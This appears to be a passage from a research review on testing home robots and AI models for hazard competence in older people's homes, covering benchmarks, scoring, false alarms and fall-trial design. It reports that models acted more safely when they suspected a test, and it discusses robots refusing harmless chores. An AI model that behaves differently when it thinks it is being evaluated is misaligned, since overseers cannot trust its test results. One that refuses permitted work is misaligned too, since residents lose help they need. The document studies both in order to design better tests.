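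This omission matters because the right answer often depends on the resident. In LBJ-Bench, putting a medicine bottle within a baby's reach counts as harm. Putting it within reach of an older person who takes the tablets every morning is helpful, unless that person has dementia and might take them twice. A model could learn to keep medicine away from babies without learning to distinguish older people who have dementia from those who don't.

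Similarly, a robot that has learned to report every object on the floor as a hazard might do well on HomeSafeBench's trip hazards. In Ruth's hallway, it would correctly report the cable, but it would also report the walking frame she depends on.

Fan and colleagues focus on older people, but they test chatbots, not robots. Their scoring rule also uses age as the main sign of danger. A request counts as unsafe if the user seems to be an older adult and the task matches one of their risk types, without precautions. A 68-year-old who can safely climb a step stool would therefore get the same warning as an unsteady 88-year-old. A chatbot also fails if it gives sound advice without acknowledging the age-related risk, so some of the low scores reflect a missing warning rather than dangerous instructions.

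### What simulations leave out

LBJ-Bench's simulator does not model fire, heat or breakage, so the benchmark automatically checks whether the robot has created a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. People who watched 100 sampled episodes agreed with the automatic check on 98 of them. The scenes include only what a robot arm can do at a table, so they do not cover hazards on floors where residents walk.

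Wet floors are a particularly important gap in these tests because older people often blame slips for their falls. Farag and colleagues chose text over simulation partly because common simulators struggle to represent properties such as "wet". A robot could therefore pass several of the tests without encountering a wet floor, one of the most familiar dangers in a bathroom.

The tests also have little variety despite their large totals. HomeSafeBench's 1,000 tasks all take place in four rooms of one simulated home, and a model might do better or worse in a home with different furniture. SayDo's 11,480 episodes repeat only eleven tasks, so Alt treats the differences between individual models as hypotheses.

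Models may also behave more safely when they suspect a test. In SayDo, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected one in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of episodes with step-by-step control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed this suspicion and 39% of the others. If that pattern holds more widely, simulations understate how often these models would cause harm in a real home.

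Tests on physical robots are rare. *Look Before You Jump In* describes an earlier study, RoboHarm, that gave VLM agents mostly harmless-sounding requests in simulation and on a real robot but included only five tasks. A version of LBJ-Bench with a real robot arm and stand-in victims is still to come.

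## How could a robot's hazard competence be tested?

A robot could answer every question about hazards correctly and still move the wrong chair, so it would need several tests, each closer to everyday life than the last. The sequence of five tests below is a proposal, not an established standard. Parts of it exist, but no robot is known to have gone through all five.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | What exists |
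|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspecting real homes alongside a panel of therapists | Whether the robot finds the hazards that professionals find | Whether it acts safely | Small pilots, mostly with one assessor as the standard |
| 2. The same room with different residents | Whether it takes the person into account | Whether it could learn the same facts for itself | A version for software agents, none known for home hazards |
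| 3. Chores in a closed-loop test, with safe control scenes | Whether it avoids harm without refusing harmless work | How it copes with real floors, heat and people | Simulations, mostly at a table |
| 4. Supervised use in homes | How often it gets in the way or nearly hurts someone | Whether it prevents injuries | Short home trials |
| 5. A randomised trial that counts falls | Whether people with the robot fall less | Which of its abilities made the difference | Trials of therapists' visits, none known of a hazard-removing robot |

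A robot should pass each test before it takes the next, because the early ones are cheap and put nobody at risk.

### Scoring a robot when experts disagree

In the panel test, the robot and perhaps five occupational therapists would separately inspect the same homes and list the hazards. The therapists should visit in person, because photographs do not show problems such as slippery floors, and should finish their lists before they see the robot's.

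Earlier studies of human assessors offer some methods that could be used to test robots. Ainuddin and colleagues trained therapists in a two-and-a-half-hour workshop, then had them score the same recordings again 18 to 76 days later to see whether their answers had changed. In HARP, the St Louis trial of home hazard removal, Stark and colleagues required assessors to score a standard example with 95% accuracy before certifying them. A robot could take a similar test, though one example would reveal little about how it performs in an unfamiliar home.

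Because two trained therapists can produce noticeably different lists, the scoring needs three categories:

- If at least four of the five therapists mark something, it is an agreed hazard, and the robot loses points for missing it.
- If one to three mark it, it is disputed. The robot loses nothing either way, and could earn credit for asking the resident about it.
- If nobody marks it, a report from the robot counts as a false alarm, unless the therapists change their minds when they look again.

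The therapists should look again at each disputed report, because the robot may have found a hazard that all five people missed. They should judge the report without knowing whether it came from the robot or a colleague.

Researchers should also score each therapist against the other four. If therapists typically find 80% of the hazards their colleagues agree on, requiring a robot to find 100% would be unreasonable.

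Existing benchmarks avoid most of this difficulty. In *Look Before You Jump In*, three people judged all 376 combinations of scene and instruction and agreed with the researchers every time. This agreement makes the scoring reliable, but it also suggests that the test contains few of the doubtful cases that are common in real homes.

### Weighting missed hazards by severity

Counting every hazard equally rewards a robot for finding whatever is easiest to see. Suppose a panel agrees on seven hazards in a home and weights each by how much harm it could do to this resident. The weights are invented.

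| Agreed hazard | Weight | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rail on the stairs | 10 | Missed | Found |
| No light between the bed and the toilet | 5 | Missed | Found |
| Five small objects on the floor | 1 each | Found all five | Missed all five |
| Share of hazards found | | 71% (5 of 7) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Share of total weight found | | 25% (5 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |

Robot A wins on a simple count, but Robot B has found the hazards most likely to put the resident in hospital.

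A weight should reflect both the chance that the hazard injures this person and how bad the injury would be. Nobody has good figures for most household hazards, so the panel would have to estimate both. Researchers should fix the weights before the test, because a manufacturer that chose them afterwards could favor its own robot. They should also publish the unweighted results.

Even if a test weights hazards by severity, a robot can make up for missing a very serious one by finding many small ones. The test could therefore automatically fail any robot that misses any of a few specified dangers, such as gas escaping from an unlit burner.

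### Changing the resident but not the room

A robot can do well in the panel test by learning what hazards usually look like. To find out whether it considers the resident, researchers could show it the same room twice, each time with a different description of the person who lives there. One description could be of Ruth, the stroke survivor who steadies herself on a hallway chair at night.

| What the robot finds | One resident | Right response | Another resident | Right response |
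|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chair in the hallway | Ruth, who holds it at night | Leave it | A man with poor sight who never uses it and has walked into it twice | Offer to move it |
| A week's tablets on the table | A woman who takes them reliably | Leave them | A man with dementia who has taken double doses | Tell the person who manages his medicines |
| A request to be handed hot tea | A man with steady hands | Hand it over | A woman with a tremor | Put it on the table beside her |

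The robot should score only when it gets both scenes in a pair right. A robot that treated every chair as a hazard would be right in half of the chair scenes but would get no pairs right. One that guessed between two responses would get a quarter of the pairs right by chance.

Some pairs of test scenarios should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the resident's name. Others should differ only in the resident's age, with balance, sight and memory kept the same. Without the age pairs, a robot could pass by assuming that everyone over 80 is frail.

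A further version would leave out the description, and the right response would then be to ask about the chair. None of these versions shows that a robot could discover the facts for itself, because the researchers have already found out that Ruth holds the chair.

### Chores with safe control scenes

LBJ-Bench, the benchmark in *Look Before You Jump In*, is a good model for testing a robot's actions. Its software checks for harm after every simulation step and counts it even if the robot then stops or refuses.

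The researchers also tested the scoring. When the robot did nothing, the software recorded no harm in any scene. When they forced every task to completion, it recorded harm in all 91 hazardous scenes and none of the 12 safe ones.

Safe scenes are essential because a robot that never moves would otherwise get a perfect safety score. But twelve safe scenes are too few to measure overcaution precisely. A robot that wrongly refused 22% of safe tasks would have about a 5% chance of accepting all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

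Three changes would make such a test more relevant to older people. All three are proposals.

1. The simulation should continue after the chore ends. A simulated resident could then walk to the toilet at night, past anything the robot had left in the way.

2. Some dangerous-sounding chores should have a safe solution. Every hazardous task in LBJ-Bench requires the robot to refuse, whereas a robot asked to tidy Ruth's cable should run it along the wall. A robot that refused would leave the hazard in place.

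3. A physical robot should repeat a sample of the chores in a furnished test flat, with a dummy in place of the resident and some of the floors wet.

A simulated resident walks only as its programmers decided, so even a longer simulation could miss the odd habits that make real homes dangerous.

### How false alarms add up

Specificity is the share of safe scenes that a robot correctly passes, and 98% sounds high. But if a robot checks 200 scenes a day and nearly all of them are safe, it will give about four false warnings a day:

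200 × (1 − 0.98) = 4

Four false warnings a day add up to about 1,460 a year. If one of the 200 daily scenes contains a real hazard and the robot detects 90% of such hazards, the resident would also hear an average of 0.9 correct warnings a day. Fewer than one warning in five would then be right.

To give only one false warning a week, the robot would need a specificity of about 99.93%. Researchers would need to test it on at least 4,200 safe scenes to show this, because a robot that just missed the target would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that many without a mistake.

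The calculation assumes that errors are independent from one check to the next. In practice, a robot might wrongly flag the same armchair as a hazard every morning. It could avoid this by remembering the resident's answer, but would need to ask again if the resident's balance changed.

Laboratory tests can badly underestimate how often a fall detector will raise false alarms at home. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) tested software that looks for falls in heat-camera video. Junca and Junca work for Senecta, the company developing the monitor. Two conventional detectors caught 94% and 100% of staged laboratory falls and wrongly reported a fall in 1.1% of other clips. At that error rate, they should have raised about 1.4 false alarms a day in the occupied room where the researchers tried them next, but they raised 14.2 and 23.9.

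Gemini 3.8 Flash, an AI model, raised no false alarms in 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life, but it caught only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see. Its instructions included a line saying that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Without that line, the model caught all nine falls and raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips, but it also reported a fall both times someone lay down on purpose.

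The evidence comes from one room over eight days, and Gemini's true rate could be as high as 1.2 false alarms a day. Still, it shows why researchers need to measure misses and false alarms together, on the exact software that will go into the home. They should also repeat each check, because Gemini changed its verdict on 4% of the laboratory requests that Junca and Junca sent twice.

### Supervised use and near misses

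The next test would put the robot into homes with someone ready to stop it. An engineer could sit in the room at first, then watch remotely, and later leave the robot unsupervised for short daytime periods. Night-time use should come last because that is when the resident is least steady and help is furthest away.

Injuries should be too rare at this stage to show how safe a robot is. If 20 households each used a robot for four weeks, the trial would cover about a year and a half of use in total. A robot that injured someone twice a year on average in every home would still have about a 5% chance of causing no injuries in that time, so an injury-free trial would not rule out a very dangerous robot.

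Near misses provide more information because they happen more often. A useful log would include:

- any stumble over the robot or something it moved
- any time a person grabs the robot for support
- any spill, dropped object or unexpected contact
- any time the supervisor stops the robot, with the reason
- any warning or change that the resident overrules

Each near-miss entry should record the time and place, and a reviewer who does not work for the manufacturer should judge how serious the incident could have been. Researchers should report the number of near misses per hour of operation, since a robot that rarely operates will have few near misses even if it is unsafe.

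A daily diary, a simple tool already used in falls research, could test part of a robot's hazard competence. Participants in a German trial of a balance-training robot kept one with separate entries for a stumble, a fall without injury and a fall with injury (Kwag, De Luca and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of a two-phase robotic-assisted and home-based training program on falls*). People forget stumbles, and those who enjoy having the robot may not want to blame it, so a diary should supplement the robot's own records.

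Current studies of robots in care facilities record less detail. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* collected ratings of how safe people felt and of collisions and falls involving the robot. It reported no adverse events, but average ratings cannot show where a collision happened or how close it came to causing a fall.

Malinsky and colleagues plan to use a patrol robot in nursing home units with 110 residents. They would introduce it about a month before testing and have it play music in the corridors three times a day, so that residents associate it with something pleasant. A settling-in period makes sense in private homes too, but researchers should record near misses during it, because the first weeks may be the most dangerous.

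### Why removed hazards are a weak substitute for prevented falls

A trial that counted hazards would be quicker and cheaper than one that counted falls. Almost every home has hazards, and researchers could see within weeks whether a robot had removed them. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate outcome, one that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

A robot could reduce the number of hazards counted in a home, the surrogate measure, without making anyone safer. It could pick up ten harmless newspapers and ignore a missing stair rail. It could also remove an object that the person holds for support, which would lower the count but raise the risk. Some falls, such as those that happen when a person turns or sits down, involve no hazard.

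In the HARP trial, hazards in the treated homes more than halved and total falls decreased, but people's first falls did not come significantly later. Stark and colleagues give no follow-up hazard count for the comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the drop in hazards the programme caused. The large English trial, OTIS, did not reduce falls, although Kawai and colleagues report that it also reduced hazards.

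A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, so a trial that measures only the surrogate can miss the harm. *A Post-Hospital Home Exercise Program Improved Mobility but Increased Falls* reports a trial with 340 people, aged 81 on average, who had recently left hospital. Half were asked to exercise at home for 15 to 20 minutes up to six times a week. After a year, their mobility had improved more than the comparison group's. But the exercise group had 177 falls and the comparison group had 123 (rate ratio 1.43, interval 1.07 to 1.93).

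One possible reason is that people who move better also move more. A tidy hallway could have a similar effect if it encouraged someone to walk without their frame.

Researchers should still count hazards in a robot trial, because the count helps explain the result. If neither hazards nor falls decreased, the robot failed to reduce hazards as intended. If hazards decreased but falls did not, reducing those hazards may be the wrong way to prevent falls.

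### How many people would a trial need?

Falls are hard to study because a few people have a great many of them. The negative binomial model allows for this with a dispersion parameter, k:

variance = mean × (1 + k × mean)

When k is 0, falls vary between people only as much as chance would produce. In HARP, k was 2.45. At an average of 1.85 falls a year, that makes the variance about 5.5 times the mean.

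Chen, Röver and colleagues (2026), in *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates*, give a formula for the size of such a trial. They apply it to asthma attacks, which also recur in the same person. For two equal groups followed for one year, it becomes:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 2k] / (ln RR)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly fall rates without and with the robot, and RR is the rate ratio. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

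Suppose the robot works as well as hazard reduction did for the high-risk group in the Cochrane review by Clemson and colleagues. Falls would drop from 1.85 a year to 1.85 × 0.62 = 1.147:

n = 7.84 × [0.541 + 0.872 + 4.90] / 0.2285 ≈ 217 per group

With the review's overall figures, falls would drop from 1.32 a year to 1.32 × 0.74 = 0.977:

n = 7.84 × [0.758 + 1.024 + 4.90] / 0.0907 ≈ 578 per group

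Some people will drop out. HARP lost almost a fifth of its participants within a year, so 20% is a reasonable allowance, but 41% left the balance-robot trial by Kwag and colleagues. Dividing by the share who stay gives the number to recruit:

| Assumptions | 38% fewer falls, from 1.85 a year | 26% fewer falls, from 1.32 a year |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8, no dropout | 104 per group | 293 per group |
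| k = 2.45, no dropout | 217 | 578 |
| k = 2.45, 20% drop out | 272 | 723 |
| k = 2.45, 41% drop out | 368 | 980 |

The value of 0.8 comes from *Can a tailored exercise and home hazard reduction program reduce the rate*, the plan for a trial with people with cognitive impairment. *Effect of a coaching intervention to enhance physical activity and prevent falls* assumed 0.65. A trial that assumed 0.8 when the true value was 2.45 would recruit about half the people it needs.

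HARP's high k of 2.45 is believable. With that k and an average of 2.3 falls a year, the model predicts that 46% of the comparison group would not fall, and 47% did not. But a few people with ten or more falls can inflate k, so another trial might find a lower value.

Planners also need to check what a published dispersion figure means. *Effectiveness of a self-managed digital exercise programme to prevent falls* uses a dispersion figure of 1.2 to calculate that a trial needs 420 people per group to detect a 20% reduction from one fall a year. That sample size fits if 1.2 is the variance divided by the mean. If 1.2 were k, the trial would need about 730 people per group. Other researchers report 1/k, so copying a figure from one paper into another's formula can produce a trial of the wrong size.

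### Designing the trial

A robot may well prevent fewer falls than a therapist who can have a contractor install grab rails. If it reduced falls by only 10% from 1.32 a year, a trial would need about 4,600 people per group, before allowing for dropout.

Showing that a robot prevents fractures would also be difficult. About 4% of the OTIS comparison group broke a bone during the trial. Even if a robot cut that rate by 38%, a trial would need roughly 2,000 people per group to detect the difference.

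Because robots are expensive, it could make sense to assign two people to the comparison group for every person given a robot. The first calculation above would then require about 166 people with robots and 332 without. After a 20% allowance for dropout, the trial would need 208 robots instead of 272. That would save about $1.9 million at the price of a Stretch 4, but the researchers would have to recruit about 80 more people overall. OTIS used a similar two-to-one split to save on therapists' visits.

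The comparison group determines what the trial can measure. Comparing the robot with ordinary care would show whether having one makes people safer overall, after counting any falls it causes. Comparing it with an identical robot whose hazard functions are switched off would show how much those functions help. If people kept tripping over the robot, its hazard functions could prevent some injuries without making people safer overall.

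Both groups must record falls in the same way. If the robot detected falls in one group while the other relied on memory, the robot group would appear to fall more. HARP's participants filled in a daily calendar and returned it every month, and the researchers telephoned anyone who reported a fall or sent nothing back. Under Cockayne and colleagues' plan for OTIS, people could join only if they had already returned at least one calendar, which reduces early dropout.

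Researchers testing a home robot should also record how long each participant spends in hospital, where the robot cannot help. Law, Sweeting and colleagues (2016) show in *Misspecification of at‐risk periods and distributional assumptions in estimating COPD exacerbation rates* that a lung-disease trial underestimates a treatment's benefit if it counts days when patients could not have had a new attack. Counting hospital days in a robot trial could cause the same error.

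### Robot trials that counted falls or injuries

No known randomised trial has tested whether a home robot that finds or removes hazards reduces falls or injuries. The trial by Kwag and colleagues comes closest, but its robot, hunova, is a balance-training machine that stays in a study centre.

The researchers randomised 292 people aged 65 and over. One group trained on hunova twice a week for 12 to 16 weeks and then exercised at home without it, while the other continued as usual. Only 157 people provided a full year of fall diaries afterwards.

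| Outcome in the follow-up year | Robot training | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls per person-year | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.08 (0.56 to 1.93) |
| Falls with injury per person-year | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.34 (0.58 to 3.09) |
| People who fell | 30% | 46% | 0.66 (0.43 to 1.01) |

After adjustment for earlier falls, the rate ratio for falls was 0.90, still with a wide interval, and the reduction in people who fell became statistically significant (0.64, 0.42 to 0.98). Even that result is uncertain because the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

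The trial was far too small to settle the question. Kwag and colleagues calculated that they needed 181 people in total to detect a 23% reduction in falls. With the fall rate and dispersion they later observed, the formula above gives about 760 per group.

The Silver Index, a fall-risk score that hunova calculates, is another doubtful surrogate in their results. It improved from 66% to 44% in the trained group and from 63% to 51% in the comparison group, but a standard walking test showed no difference between the groups. People who had practised on hunova may simply have become better at its tests, and the researchers suggest that familiarity explains the improvement among people who had not trained.

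Other studies of care robots are smaller or measure something else. *Effect of Robotic Delivery of Physical Activity and Fall Prevention Exercise* followed five people for four weeks and measured balance and confidence. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pooled six randomised trials with 650 people and found a small-to-moderate improvement in symptoms such as agitation and anxiety.

*Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, a review, mentions one robot that "prevented unexpected falls". Testing such a claim requires a comparison group, because a person whom the robot steadies after a stumble might have recovered alone.

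### How would regulators class such a robot?

Which American agency would regulate a home robot depends largely on what the manufacturer claims it does. The law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or preventing disease or affecting how the body functions. A fall is not a disease, so a robot sold to keep floors clear would probably be an ordinary consumer product, regulated by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Adult bed rails set a precedent, since the Commission regulates some and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates those with a medical purpose.

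European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers the prevention of disease, but for injuries it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. Under a literal reading, a machine that prevents injuries by picking up rugs is not a medical device. It would still have to meet the rules for machinery and product safety.

The table applies these definitions to possible claims. The classifications are inferences, and a regulator could decide differently.

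| Claim | Probable class |
|---|---|
| "Keeps your hallway clear" | Consumer product |
| "Warns you about trip hazards" | Consumer product |
| "Measures your walking and predicts your risk of falling" | Probably a medical device |
| "Prevents falls in people with Parkinson's disease" | Probably a medical device |
| "Supports your weight if your legs are weak" | Medical device |

Regulators review some medical devices less strictly than others. The FDA puts bed alarms, which sound when a patient tries to get up, in class I, its lowest-risk group, and powered leg exoskeletons in class II. In the EU, medical software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it.

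The US Federal Trade Commission also expects companies to have sound scientific evidence for health claims in advertising, generally from randomised trials in people. A company could therefore sell a tidying robot without showing that it prevents falls, but it would need a trial much like the one described above to advertise "38% fewer falls".
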